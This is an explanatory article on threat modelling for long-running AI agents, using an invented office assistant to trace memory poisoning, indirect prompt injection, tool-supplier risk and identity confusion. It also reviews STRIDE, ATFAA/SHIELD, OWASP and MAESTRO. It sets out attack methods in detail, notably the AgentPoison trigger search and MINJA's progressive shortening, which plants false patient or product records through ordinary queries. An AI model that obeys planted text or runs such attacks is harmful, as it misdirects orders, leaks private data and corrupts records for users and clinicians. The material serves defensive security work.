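# Threat modelling for long-running AI agents: poisoned memory, compromised tools and confused identity

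## How a long-running agent works and what a threat model lists

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a mail search, reads the result and plans again until it has an answer. A long-running agent also keeps notes between tasks, so a sentence it read in March can change what it does in May. Threat modelling is an older practice from software security in which engineers review a system's design and list the ways an attacker could misuse it. Long-running agents add new threats to this list, because an outsider can plant text in their memory, corrupt tools they rely on, or impersonate people they obey.

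### Two sessions with an office assistant

Dana, an invented character, manages the office of a small architecture firm. Her assistant is an agent that can search her mailbox, send mail from it, change her calendar, and open files on the firm's shared drive. Each task is a session, and each session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can read at one time.

On a Monday, Dana asks which of the weekend's messages need an answer. The program that runs the model assembles one long text containing the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by a description of each tool and Dana's request. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so instead of an answer it outputs a structured request to call the mail search with certain search terms. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the whole text.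 *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes sample code with the same loop, which stops when the model's output contains no further tool call. The code gives every tool result the role "user", the same role as the person's own request, and only an inner tag marks the block as a tool result.

In one of the weekend's messages, Northgate Timber, a supplier, gives a new email address for its accounts desk and asks for purchase orders to be sent there from now on. The assistant puts this in its list, Dana reads it, and the session ends. Before the program discards the context window, it writes a line to long-term memory, the store that later sessions read: orders for Northgate go to the new address.

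Three weeks later, Dana opens a new session and asks the assistant to send Northgate the timber order for a house extension. The program searches memory for entries that resemble the request, finds the line about the address and adds it to the context window with her request. The assistant sends the order to the new address. Dana didn't mention an address in this session, and the original message is not in the context window.

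If a stranger wrote that message instead of Northgate, the order has gone to the stranger, even though every component worked as its developer intended. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content into long-term memory so that it shapes later behaviour. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) illustrates its attack with an almost identical case, an email about a colleague's supposed change of address. The agent in the paper's model watches the inbox and starts work without being asked whenever a message or calendar invitation arrives, so an outsider can begin a session by sending mail.

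Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, write the two memory steps as a pair of equations:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, request)

M_t is everything in memory after session t ends, and M_{t-1} is everything in memory after the previous session. Memory starts empty, at M_0. U, for update, is everything the memory system does when it writes, such as picking out facts, merging entries and linking them. "Session t" means the full record of the session: the request, each action and its result, and the final response. In the second line, ρ (rho) is the retrieval step, which takes the old memory and the new request and returns c_t, the entries that go into the context window with the request.

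By the first equation, M_{t-1} depends on M_{t-2}, which depends on M_{t-3}, and so on back to the first session. The memory that the assistant reads before it starts work today can therefore carry a trace of any document it opened in any earlier session. The definition of U also doesn't separate Dana's words from the supplier's, since both belong to the session record. The equations simplify the timing by putting a single write after each session. In Isabella He's examples, however, the memory tool lets the model write files in the middle of a task, and an automatic instruction has it view its memory directory before it does anything else.

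### What the memory holds

Agents keep four kinds of record, often together. An extracted fact is a short statement, such as the Northgate address. A log keeps messages and tool calls word for word, usually with the time. A summary condenses a session into a paragraph or a page. A stored past case records the steps the agent took on an earlier task and how it turned out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that look up the most similar past cases and use the successful ones as worked examples and the failures as warnings.

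Surveys of agent memory take their terms from psychology. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates episodic memory, for particular events with a time and place, from semantic memory, for general facts. The scheme that *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls neuropsychological also includes procedural memory, for skills, and working memory, for the current contents of the context window. Logs and past cases are mostly episodic memory, and extracted facts are mostly semantic.

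How one type of memory turns into another matters more to an attacker than what the types are called. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles product returns. The agent stores each request in memory as an event. After hundreds of requests, it may store a general rule about which damaged goods qualify for express replacement. The rule then applies to every customer, and someone reading it can no longer see which cases it came from or who filed them.

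Compaction can lose the origin of a statement in much the same way, inside a single session. When the context window fills up, the program has the model summarise the session so far and continues from the summary alone. Isabella He tried this on a research agent that had to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Without compaction, the context grew to 335,279 tokens. With compaction set to start at 180,000 tokens, a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced all earlier turns once the second batch of documents arrived. A check for six details found the three central facts in the summary but not the three obscure table entries. This was one run, and the check searched for short strings such as "18", which could appear by chance, so the evidence that some details were lost is stronger than the evidence that others were kept.

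User messages and tool results go into the same summary. The default instructions for writing it cover the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but not who said what. In the short demonstration version of the code, the summary comes back as a message in the user's role, so a sentence from a stranger's document can appear in the same role as Dana's own requests.

### Where the tools come from

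An agent can use tools that its developer didn't write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call such tools. In the design described in MCP's *Architecture* (2025), the application that Dana uses is the host, and it runs one client for each server. Servers offer tools to call, data to read or ready-made prompts. Dana's application might use one server for mail and another for the calendar. The host keeps the full conversation, while each server should receive only what it needs and should not be able to see into the other servers. This separates the servers from one another, but the model still reads descriptions and results from all of them in one context window.

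In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, whose main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, removed the opening handshake and the protocol's own sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These sessions were connections between a client and a server, not tasks. A server that needs to carry state from one call to the next can now issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. State that used to be held in the connection now travels through the context window, mixed with everything else there.

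The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context. The specification recommends a human in the loop but does not prescribe a particular form of oversight. The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision requires clients to treat tool annotations, which are a server's own notes on how its tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

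### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its developer or user never gave. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system's input, as when a visitor to a company's website tells the support chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the agent reads while doing a task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

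David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how a language model works. The model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The system prompt, Dana's request, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email are all in that sequence. Labels mark the parts, and training makes a model more likely to treat each part as labelled, but the labels are tokens too. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the input separately so that the engine can never interpret it as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for input.

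David C expects that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. His argument concerns whether the vulnerability can be eliminated, and it includes no estimate of how often attacks succeed. The practical advice that follows is to limit the agent's actions with ordinary code outside the model. He likes a rule from an online exchange between two developers that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading mail from strangers would temporarily lose every tool that a stranger may not use.

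Memory makes this rule harder to apply. In the session three weeks later, Dana's assistant reads only a line from its own notes, not mail from strangers. To lower the assistant's privileges at the right moment, the program would need that line's provenance, a record of where it came from and who vouched for it.

### What a threat model lists

A threat model for the assistant first lists the assets: Dana's mailbox, the firm's files, the power to write to clients in her name, and the memory itself. It then describes the adversary and what that person can and cannot do. Torres and colleagues assume a trusted user and an adversary who can only send messages, with no access to the user's account or the memory store. An adversary inside the organisation or one of its partners knows colleagues' names and current projects, and so can write a more convincing message than an outsider who has only public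 information. The model also lists the entry points for the adversary's text, such as incoming mail, calendar invitations, shared documents and tool descriptions. It marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Finally, it lists the harms, which for Torres and colleagues are wrong outputs or actions, leaked private information, covert reports to an outsider, and actions beyond the agent's remit.

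The best-known procedure for filling in such a list comes from Microsoft. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues have engineers draw the system as a diagram of data flows, data stores, processes and outside parties, and mark the trust boundaries. The engineers then check each element against six threats whose initials spell STRIDE. Each breaks one property that a secure system should have. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines each threat; spoofing, for example, is "pretending to be someone or something else".

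| Threat | Property it breaks | An example with Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes under Dana's display name, and the assistant follows the instructions. |
| Tampering | Integrity | A false email leads the assistant to overwrite a supplier's correct address in memory. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A damaging message leaves Dana's account, and the logs cannot settle whether she or the assistant sent it. |
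| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Hidden text in a shared document gets the assistant to attach a client's plans to a reply. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages fills memory with junk, and retrieval no longer finds the useful entries. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A visitor who may only propose meeting times gets the assistant to open the payroll folder. |

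The categories are more a checklist than a classification. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that they overlap a good deal. The Northgate message, for example, begins as spoofing, then tampers with memory and finally discloses an order. Security researchers have since drawn up lists specifically for agents, including one with nine threats.

The diagram needs more care than the checklist. A first drawing puts Dana's assistant and its memory store inside one trust boundary, because only the assistant writes to the store. Hernan and colleagues describe a standing disagreement about data flows within a trust boundary. A strict theorist would ignore them because both ends are trusted, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. With agent memory, the practitioner has the better argument, because even if no outsider can tamper with the store, as Torres and colleagues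 assume, it may still contain a stranger's sentence that the agent itself wrote down. Hernan and colleagues also say that every data store on the diagram must have a writer and a reader. For Dana's assistant, the writer is Monday's session and the reader is a session three weeks later, so the data flow between them crosses a boundary that a drawing of a single session would leave out.

### How this differs from a chatbot

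A stateless chatbot starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones. If a stranger's text misleads it, the user gets a bad answer, but the error doesn't carry over to the next conversation. An agent with memory keeps its state, so the error can persist. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent that has stored the instruction as a preference may apply it to every invoice.

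A chatbot's output is also only text, which a person reads before acting on it, but the assistant's actions have direct effects. Once it has sent the order to the wrong address, deleting the memory entry protects only later orders. David C suggests measuring the potential damage by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Harmless steps can also combine into harm. Looking up Thursday's appointments and answering a supplier's question about delivery times are both routine, but together they can tell a stranger when the office will be empty. Memory entries can combine in the same way. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark, MemPoison, in which filters let through records that did harm only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them. A filter that judges one entry or action at a time has little evidence of the danger. Hernan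 and colleagues gave a similar warning about ordinary software, where threats often appear only after engineers join systems that were each safe alone.

Finally, the assistant acts on behalf of others. A principal is a person or system whose instructions an agent is meant to follow, and Dana's assistant has at least two, Dana and the developer who wrote the system prompt. It also reads messages from colleagues, suppliers, strangers and other firms' agents, and anything it does in response uses Dana's account and permissions. Before it acts on a request, it has to establish who is asking and whether they are allowed to, but much of its evidence is text that any of these senders could have written.

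## The nine-threat model and other published lists

STRIDE is older than language models, and engineers have to work out how its six categories, such as tampering and spoofing, apply to an agent. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) list nine threats specific to agents. Both work in security at Amazon Web Services, but the paper is separate from their jobs. They call the list the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) and pair it with six defences called SHIELD.

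The threats fall into five domains. Cognitive architecture covers attacks on the agent's reasoning and goals (T1 and T2 in the table). Temporal persistence covers attacks that persist in the agent's memory (T3), and operational execution covers misuse of its tools and computing resources (T4 and T5). Trust boundary violations exploit mistaken beliefs about who is speaking or how far to trust them (T6 and T7). Governance circumvention targets the reviewers and logs that should catch the other attacks (T8 and T9).

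Each threat has three ratings. Likelihood runs from low to high, and high means the attack exploits common weaknesses and needs little access or knowledge. Impact can be medium, severe or critical. Difficulty of detection runs from low to extreme, and extreme means only specialised analysis could distinguish the attack from normal operation.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Likelihood | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Main defences |
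|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Reasoning path hijacking | Tampering | High | Critical | "Severe" | Heuristic monitoring |
| T2 Objective corruption and drift | Tampering | Medium | Critical | High | Heuristic monitoring |
| T3 Memory poisoning and belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure | High | Severe, possibly critical | Extreme | Integrity verification |
| T4 Unauthorised action | Elevation of privilege | High | Critical | High | Segmentation, escalation control |
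| T5 Resource manipulation | Denial of service | High | Medium | Low | Segmentation |
| T6 Identity spoofing | Spoofing | High | Critical | High | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| T7 Manipulation of human trust | Spoofing | "Very High" | Severe | Extreme | Decentralised oversight |
| T8 Oversight saturation | Denial of service | High | Severe | Medium | Decentralised oversight |
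| T9 Governance evasion | Repudiation | Medium | Severe | Extreme | Logging immutability, heuristic monitoring |

### Attacks on reasoning, goals and actions

In reasoning path hijacking, an attacker can steer an agent by giving it a false premise instead of an order. A model that works through a problem in steps bases each step on text in its context window, so an attacker who controls some of that text can lead it to a wrong conclusion. Narajala and Narayan give the example of an agent that processes financial documents. An attacker inserts evaluation criteria that contradict the real ones, and the agent then approves transactions that break compliance rules and writes a justification that looks consistent. A reviewer who reads only the justification will find no fault in it, because the error is in the premise the attacker supplied.

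Objective drift changes the agent's goals. An attacker can cause it in one step, by altering a stored goal or the reward signal that trains the agent, or gradually, with feedback that favours slightly wrong behaviour over many sessions. In the paper's example, feedback teaches a security agent to put speed before verification until it accepts suspicious access patterns as "efficiency optimizations". Whether an outsider can do this depends on how the agent learns. If the model behind Dana's assistant doesn't change between sessions, her feedback can affect later behaviour only through what the assistant stores. For such an agent, objective drift is a slow form of memory poisoning, and Narajala and Narayan note that one may lead to the other.

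Unauthorised action means that the attacker gets the agent to use its tools in ways its permissions were supposed to rule out. Sometimes this takes a single call. An agent meant only to classify documents might run a database query because someone put query language in a document's metadata and the tool didn't check its input. In other cases the harm comes from a sequence of calls. Suppose an agent may retrieve customer records and may also run code in an environment that is poorly isolated from the network. If the agent passes the records to the code, they can leave the company, and an access rule that checks one call at a time would allow both calls.

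Apart from memory poisoning and identity spoofing, four threats remain. Resource manipulation uses inputs that trigger heavy processing, which slows the agent down or runs up its costs. Manipulation of human trust uses the agent's confident or urgent output to persuade a person to take a harmful step. Oversight saturation floods reviewers with trivial alerts so that they miss serious ones. Governance evasion spreads an attack across several agents, or keeps each step below the alarm threshold, so that investigators can't work out who was responsible.

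### The belief loop

Narajala and Narayan's account of memory poisoning includes a loop in which the agent produces evidence for its own mistake. They outline it for an agent that judges whether access to a system is authorised. The example below follows their steps with invented details.

An attacker plants a false exception in the agent's knowledge base, which says that night-time logins by a certain contractor are approved maintenance. When the contractor's account logs in at two in the morning, the agent searches its knowledge base, finds the exception, classes the login as authorised and logs the decision. The next night, the same search returns both the exception and the log entry, so the agent now has a precedent as well as a rule. After ten nights it has ten precedents, all based on the planted exception.

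Suppose that one honest, independent review would triple the odds that the contractor's logins are legitimate. Ten such reviews would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten reviews that all relied on the same planted entry add no evidence beyond that entry, so they should leave the odds unchanged. A language model doesn't calculate odds this way, but it faces the same problem, because records of ten dependent reviews look just like records of ten independent ones unless each record includes what the decision relied on.

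The loop also makes clean-up harder. If an administrator deletes the exception, the ten log entries remain and still support the same conclusion. To remove its content, the administrator has to trace every entry that descends from it. Narajala and Narayan didn't test the loop in an experiment. For the planting step, they cite AgentPoison, an earlier attack on agents' memory and knowledge bases.

### Identity coherence

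One of ATFAA's four principles, identity coherence, bears directly on the question of who is asking. It means keeping the identities of agents, users and systems distinct and verifiable. In Dana's firm, these would be Dana's assistant, Dana herself, and services such as the mail server.

When the assistant sends mail from Dana's account, the recipient sees Dana's name, and the server may record only her account. Narajala and Narayan use the term "identity transition zone" for a point like this, where an agent's action becomes attributed to a human. One danger is that the agent inherits all of the person's permissions. If a supplier's message leads the assistant to open the payroll folder, the file server checks whether Dana may open it. She may, so the folder opens, and no part of the system checks where the request originated. To prevent this, each request would need to carry the names of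 the agent and the person it is acting for, and ideally a record of what prompted it.

Identity spoofing in ATFAA also covers more familiar attacks, in which someone passes as a trusted agent by stealing an API key (a password that one program uses with another) or altering a login token. Better authentication helps against these attacks, but it doesn't help with the payroll folder, because every login there was genuine.

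### The six SHIELD defences

Segmentation puts strict boundaries between an agent's capabilities, data sources and running environments, so that a compromised part can't reach the rest. Narajala and Narayan list it as a defence against unauthorised action, resource manipulation and confusion between agent and human identities. Escalation control gives the agent the fewest permissions it can work with and checks each sensitive call in context. Any extra permission expires once the task is done. It is meant to prevent unauthorised action and identity spoofing.

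Integrity verification uses cryptographic hashes and signatures to detect changes to code, models and stored memory. It is the main defence against memory poisoning and also protects trust between agents. Heuristic monitoring builds a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, which should expose hijacked reasoning, drift and attackers who adapt to the controls. Logging immutability uses signed logs that nobody can rewrite to defend against governance evasion. Decentralised oversight spreads approval of critical actions over several independent people or systems to counter manipulated trust and overloaded reviewers.

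Two of these pairings look weak against an outsider. A hash shows whether an entry has changed since it was written. In the Northgate case, the assistant itself wrote down the stranger's address and nobody changed the entry afterwards, so the hash would match. It would also match for every log entry in the belief loop. Integrity verification stops an attacker who breaks into the memory store, but Torres and colleagues assume the adversary cannot do that.

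Heuristic monitoring has a similar difficulty with drift. Narajala and Narayan recommend retraining the monitor regularly on new data, but if the agent's behaviour changes slowly enough, the baseline will change with it. They also recommend that analysts validate the anomalies the monitor flags, which can't help with behaviour it never flags. Segmentation and escalation control avoid this problem because they limit what the agent can do, regardless of what it has come to believe. However, they require frequent identity checks for users, and their boundaries are hard to maintain when an agent needs flexible access.

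### How well supported the framework is

Narajala and Narayan describe their framework as mainly theoretical. They reviewed research from 2023 to 2025, reasoned about common agent designs and had a panel of seven security researchers and AI practitioners comment on a draft. Their case studies include Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that hostile users quickly pushed into producing offensive output. That case is poor evidence about agents with tools. They did not do extensive red teaming, in which testers attack live systems to find out which attacks work, and they name it as the next step. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for threats than for predicting what will happen.

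The ratings need more caution than the list. Two aren't on the paper's own scales. Reasoning path hijacking has a detection rating of "Severe", which belongs to the impact scale, and trust manipulation has a likelihood of "Very High", which is above the top of the likelihood scale. These may be slips, but a team ranking the threats would have to guess what the ratings mean. The ratings also separate the threats poorly. Seven of the nine have a likelihood of high or above and none is low, while unauthorised action and identity spoofing have the same three ratings. A firm would do better to set priorities based on its own system, starting with who can get text into the agent's memory and what the agent can do without approval.

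The list also leaves out ordinary threats, such as a stolen laptop, because Narajala and Narayan gave priority to threats that are unique to agents or much worse in them. More surprisingly, it has no separate entry for a compromised tool supplier, although the paper's background section warns about third-party modules.

### OWASP, MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS

The list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, does have an entry for tool suppliers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it that December in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. ATFAA has no separate entries for supply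 chains or cascading failures, but it does have them for resource manipulation and governance evasion, which OWASP does not list separately.

OWASP's list is more closely tied to real events. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that its ten entries "are not theoretical risks" and name an example for six of them, including EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They name no example for the other four, which include identity and privilege abuse.

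The ten risks were still OWASP's reference list in May 2026, when it published a table matching them to AIUC-1, a standard against which outside auditors certify agents. Christian Schneider, who reviews the security of agent systems, works through this table in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026). He writes that AIUC-1 has no separate requirement to label retrieved text with its source. A firm could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to trace the Northgate address to a stranger's email. OWASP warns in the table that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

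MAESTRO, a framework from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, starts from the parts of a system. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes how engineers examine each layer of an agent and then the interactions between layers. The original seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. Schneider uses them at the end of a review to check that he hasn't overlooked a part of the system. This seems sensible, since even a complete list of layers doesn't show which attacks to expect.

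In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), a new version, for open peer review. It has ten layers in three domains, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management cutting across the others. The alliance's companion architecture, *AI Agents* (2026), names the domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; agency, environment and execution; and governance and accountability.

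MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Narajala and Narayan criticised it in April 2025 for leaning towards attacks on classical machine learning. The criticism applies less now that ATLAS covers more attacks on agents. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists entries added that October for poisoning an agent's memory or a conversation thread, changing the agent's configuration, and leaking data through its tool calls. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the change, counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. More agent techniques followed in February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

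*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored sixteen such frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic documents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, while a US Department of Defense toolkit scored highest on system development and operation. Outside OWASP, ATFAA with SHIELD was the most specific about how agents are built.

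These rankings aren't enough to decide which framework to use. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative model produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of multi-agent systems, and a certified practitioner did the initial review. Some entries involve no attacker, such as customer service agents that keep passing a caller to one another. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, so their overall figure of 65.3% must use a looser measure of coverage. They don't compare OWASP with MAESTRO, because they count MAESTRO among OWASP's documents.

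The study's descriptions are more useful than its scores. For memory poisoning, Nguyen and colleagues report that OWASP recommends checking content on every write, recording its source, giving more weight to trusted entries at retrieval, and being able to roll memory back. These controls apply to a false sentence that the agent stored itself, which SHIELD's hash checks would accept as genuine.

### Components or whole paths

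Reviewers usually go through a system one component at a time, and with any of these lists they can miss an attack that passes through several components. Schneider shows how an email assistant could pass such a review. The mailbox requires a login. The retrieval system filters what it reads, and only authorised staff can change the system prompt. Every tool is on an approved list and checks permissions. Yet an attacker's email can enter through the mailbox, come back in a search, alter the agent's plan and lead to a tool call that sends private data out. EchoLeak worked roughly this way, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

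Schneider explains that a component review checks for broken parts, but here every part works as designed. The review also doesn't check whether the agent's later reasoning will depend on text that an attacker wrote earlier. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on a network-monitoring agent, has the same main title as Narajala and Narayan's paper and makes much the same criticism. It argues that STRIDE and OWASP's earlier list for language models can't be used to trace a threat through memory, planning and tools, so it uses MAESTRO instead.

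Schneider himself answers that STRIDE can be applied to a whole attack path. He writes that a reviewer who does this will see that an EchoLeak-style attack is not compliant. Narajala and Narayan unintentionally lend this some support in ATFAA, where they found a STRIDE category for each of their nine threats. The old categories therefore seem broad enough, and the fault lies in applying them to one component at a time. In Dana's case, the mail search, memory write, retrieval and sending of the order would each pass review on its own. As one path, they begin with a stranger posing as Northgate (spoofing), continue with a wrong address in memory (tampering) and end with an order in the stranger's inbox (information disclosure).

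Schneider's example shows that a component review can miss an attack, but not how often this happens. He draws on his own consulting work rather than on a trial in which two teams reviewed the same system by different methods.

Path analysis also takes more work. An agent with ten tools has 10⁴, or 10,000, possible sequences of four calls, even before memory links one session to another. That is more than anyone will review, so Schneider instead lists the places where outside text can enter, follows a realistic attack from each, and draws the most dangerous ones as attack trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. In one of his trees, the goal is to steal a developer's credentials. The attack succeeds only if the developer installs a malicious tool server, hostile instructions reach the agent, the server has access to the credentials,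 and the agent can contact the attacker's machine. Blocking any one of these conditions stops the attack. But the instructions can arrive in a new tool's description or through a later change to an approved tool, so a defender who chooses to block that condition has to close both routes.

He then checks each type of session for what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, takes in text from unvetted sources, and can send information out. If a session has all three, Schneider removes one. Memory makes this check easy to get wrong, because a session that opens no outside mail may still retrieve text from memory that a stranger wrote. The check works only if the reviewer treats memory as untrusted until its provenance shows otherwise, and traces each entry back to the session that wrote it.

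## Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

Only Dana's own sessions write to her assistant's memory. Other agents keep a single memory for all their users, because the answer to one person's question may help with another's. M_t, in the notation of Yang and colleagues, then depends on every user's earlier sessions. An attacker with an account on such an agent can write to the memory that other people's sessions read, just by asking the agent questions.

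The first attack on agent memory, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), needed far more access than that. It assumed an attacker who could insert records directly into the store and inspect the embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. Each planted record pairs a harmful action with an ordinary question plus a trigger, a short string of tokens. The attacker searches for a trigger that gives all questions containing it similar lists of numbers, far from those of ordinary questions. A question with the trigger then retrieves the planted records, while other questions retrieve genuine ones.

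Chen and colleagues tried this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent. When a question contained the trigger, the agents retrieved only planted records 81.2% of the time, and the attack had its intended final effect 62.6% of the time. The success rate of over 80% in the abstract matches only the retrieval figure. The attacker also has to get the trigger into someone else's question.

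*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, March 2025, revised February 2026) describes MINJA, an attack that has neither requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers.

### How the false record gets written

One of the paper's agents, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about patients by writing and running database code. It stores each question with its reasoning and code. When a new question arrives, EHRAgent adds the four records with the most similar questions to the context window as worked examples.

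Suppose the attacker wants every question about patient A to return patient B's data. A doctor who asks for A's prescriptions would then see B's. The ideal malicious record for this purpose is an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that looks up B. Dong and colleagues write it as

(a_v, [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}])

where a_v is a harmless question that names the victim v, and R_{a_t} is the reasoning that would answer the same question about the target t. Between them stand the bridging steps, b_{v,t}, which claim that A's data is now stored under B. Without this claim, the agent would have no reason to go from one patient to the other. Since the claim mentions only the two patients, it fits any later question about A, whether the doctor asks about weight, drugs or costs.

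The attacker can't write this record, so they have to get the agent to produce it. They ask a question about A and claim, in an appended note called the indication prompt, that the records have moved. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it as its first reasoning step and answers from B's data. The program then stores the exchange. At this stage the stored question still includes the note.

The attacker then removes the note piece by piece, which Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. The second query repeats the question with the last part of the note cut off. The program retrieves the first exchange as a worked example because the two queries are nearly identical, and the agent copies its reasoning despite the shorter note. In the patient example, the note is gone after four cuts, and the agent still looks up B. Each step relies on the record of the previous one, much as in the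 belief loop that Narajala and Narayan described but didn't test. A reviewer who reads only the final question will find nothing wrong with it.

Shortening also makes the record easier to retrieve, because the program ranks stored questions by their similarity to the new one. Dong and colleagues' agents compare embeddings, but the effect is easier to see with edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If a doctor asks a 60-character question that the attacker has already asked, and the stored copy ends with a 90-character note, the two are 90 edits apart. A stored question from an honest user about the same patient might be only 35 edits away, and would rank higher. Without the note, the attacker's copy is identical to the doctor's question, so the distance is zero.

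In the paper's own test on three pairs of medications, removing the shortening step cut the injection rate from 93.3% to 75.6%. The finished attack's success rate fell much less, from 87.8% to 82.2%. The notes apparently did little to hinder retrieval, perhaps because the honest questions in the test never mentioned the victim term and so offered little competition.

### What Dong and colleagues measured

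Besides EHRAgent, they attacked RAP, a shopping agent in a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, and a question-answering agent they built themselves and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old. For each combination, they chose nine pairs of victim and target. They mixed 15 attack questions per pair with 50 benign ones (10 and 30 for MMLU), then asked the agent new questions about the victim.

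Injection success is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning. Attack success is the share of later questions about the victim for which the agent's answer contained that reasoning.

| Task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients swapped (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, medications swapped (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
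| Shopping, products swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, products swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, answers altered | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, answers altered | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than two points in the hospital and shopping tests, so users would have had little sign of a problem. On the exam it fell by ten points. The exam attack was also easy to notice because it moved the answer four letters along the alphabet, so a question with options A to D would get an answer such as F.

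The newer GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4 on the shopping task. Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on the exam, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Changing the embedding model or adding random noise to the embeddings made little difference.

The amount of honest material in memory mattered more, at least for swapped patients. As the number of honest questions rose from 25 to 100, attack success for swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Injection success fell to 82.2%, although the paper's text reports it as above 90% throughout. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in this dataset are short and similar across patients, so records about other people crowd out the planted ones. With swapped medications, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time at 100 honest questions, and the shopping results hardly changed.

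### Who shares a memory

All of this assumes that the attacker and the victim share a memory. Dong and colleagues call this design common and cite several research systems. They also cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but its name suggests training on users' data, which is different from putting one user's memories into another's context window. For systems that give each user a separate memory, they propose that the attacker hijack the victim's account, but an attacker who has done that has less need for a subtle attack.

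In the hospital example, an outsider would first need a clinician's login, because EHRAgent's users are clinicians. That login would already let the outsider query patients' records, and MINJA would also let them change what other clinicians see.

Agents that serve the public are easier to reach. An agent that handles product returns and learns from every request has to take questions from anyone who has bought something. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) points to workplace assistants in services such as Slack, where one agent serves a whole channel and builds up a memory from its conversations. (A separate July paper on persistent threats and blind spots in agent memory is also called *MemPoison* (2026).) If Dana's firm put its assistant in a channel with an outside contractor, the contractor could write to a memory that the whole office relies on.

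Giving each user a separate memory prevents this attack, but the agent can no longer learn from other people's questions. It also doesn't prevent poisoning through documents and emails that a user's own agent reads and stores.

### When the memory already holds honest records

A patient in a real hospital would usually have a history of honest questions. Chen and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that an almost empty memory makes an attack much easier. EHRAgent came with four records in its memory, and nearly every attack they tried on it worked, so they added 700 more records to make the test harder.

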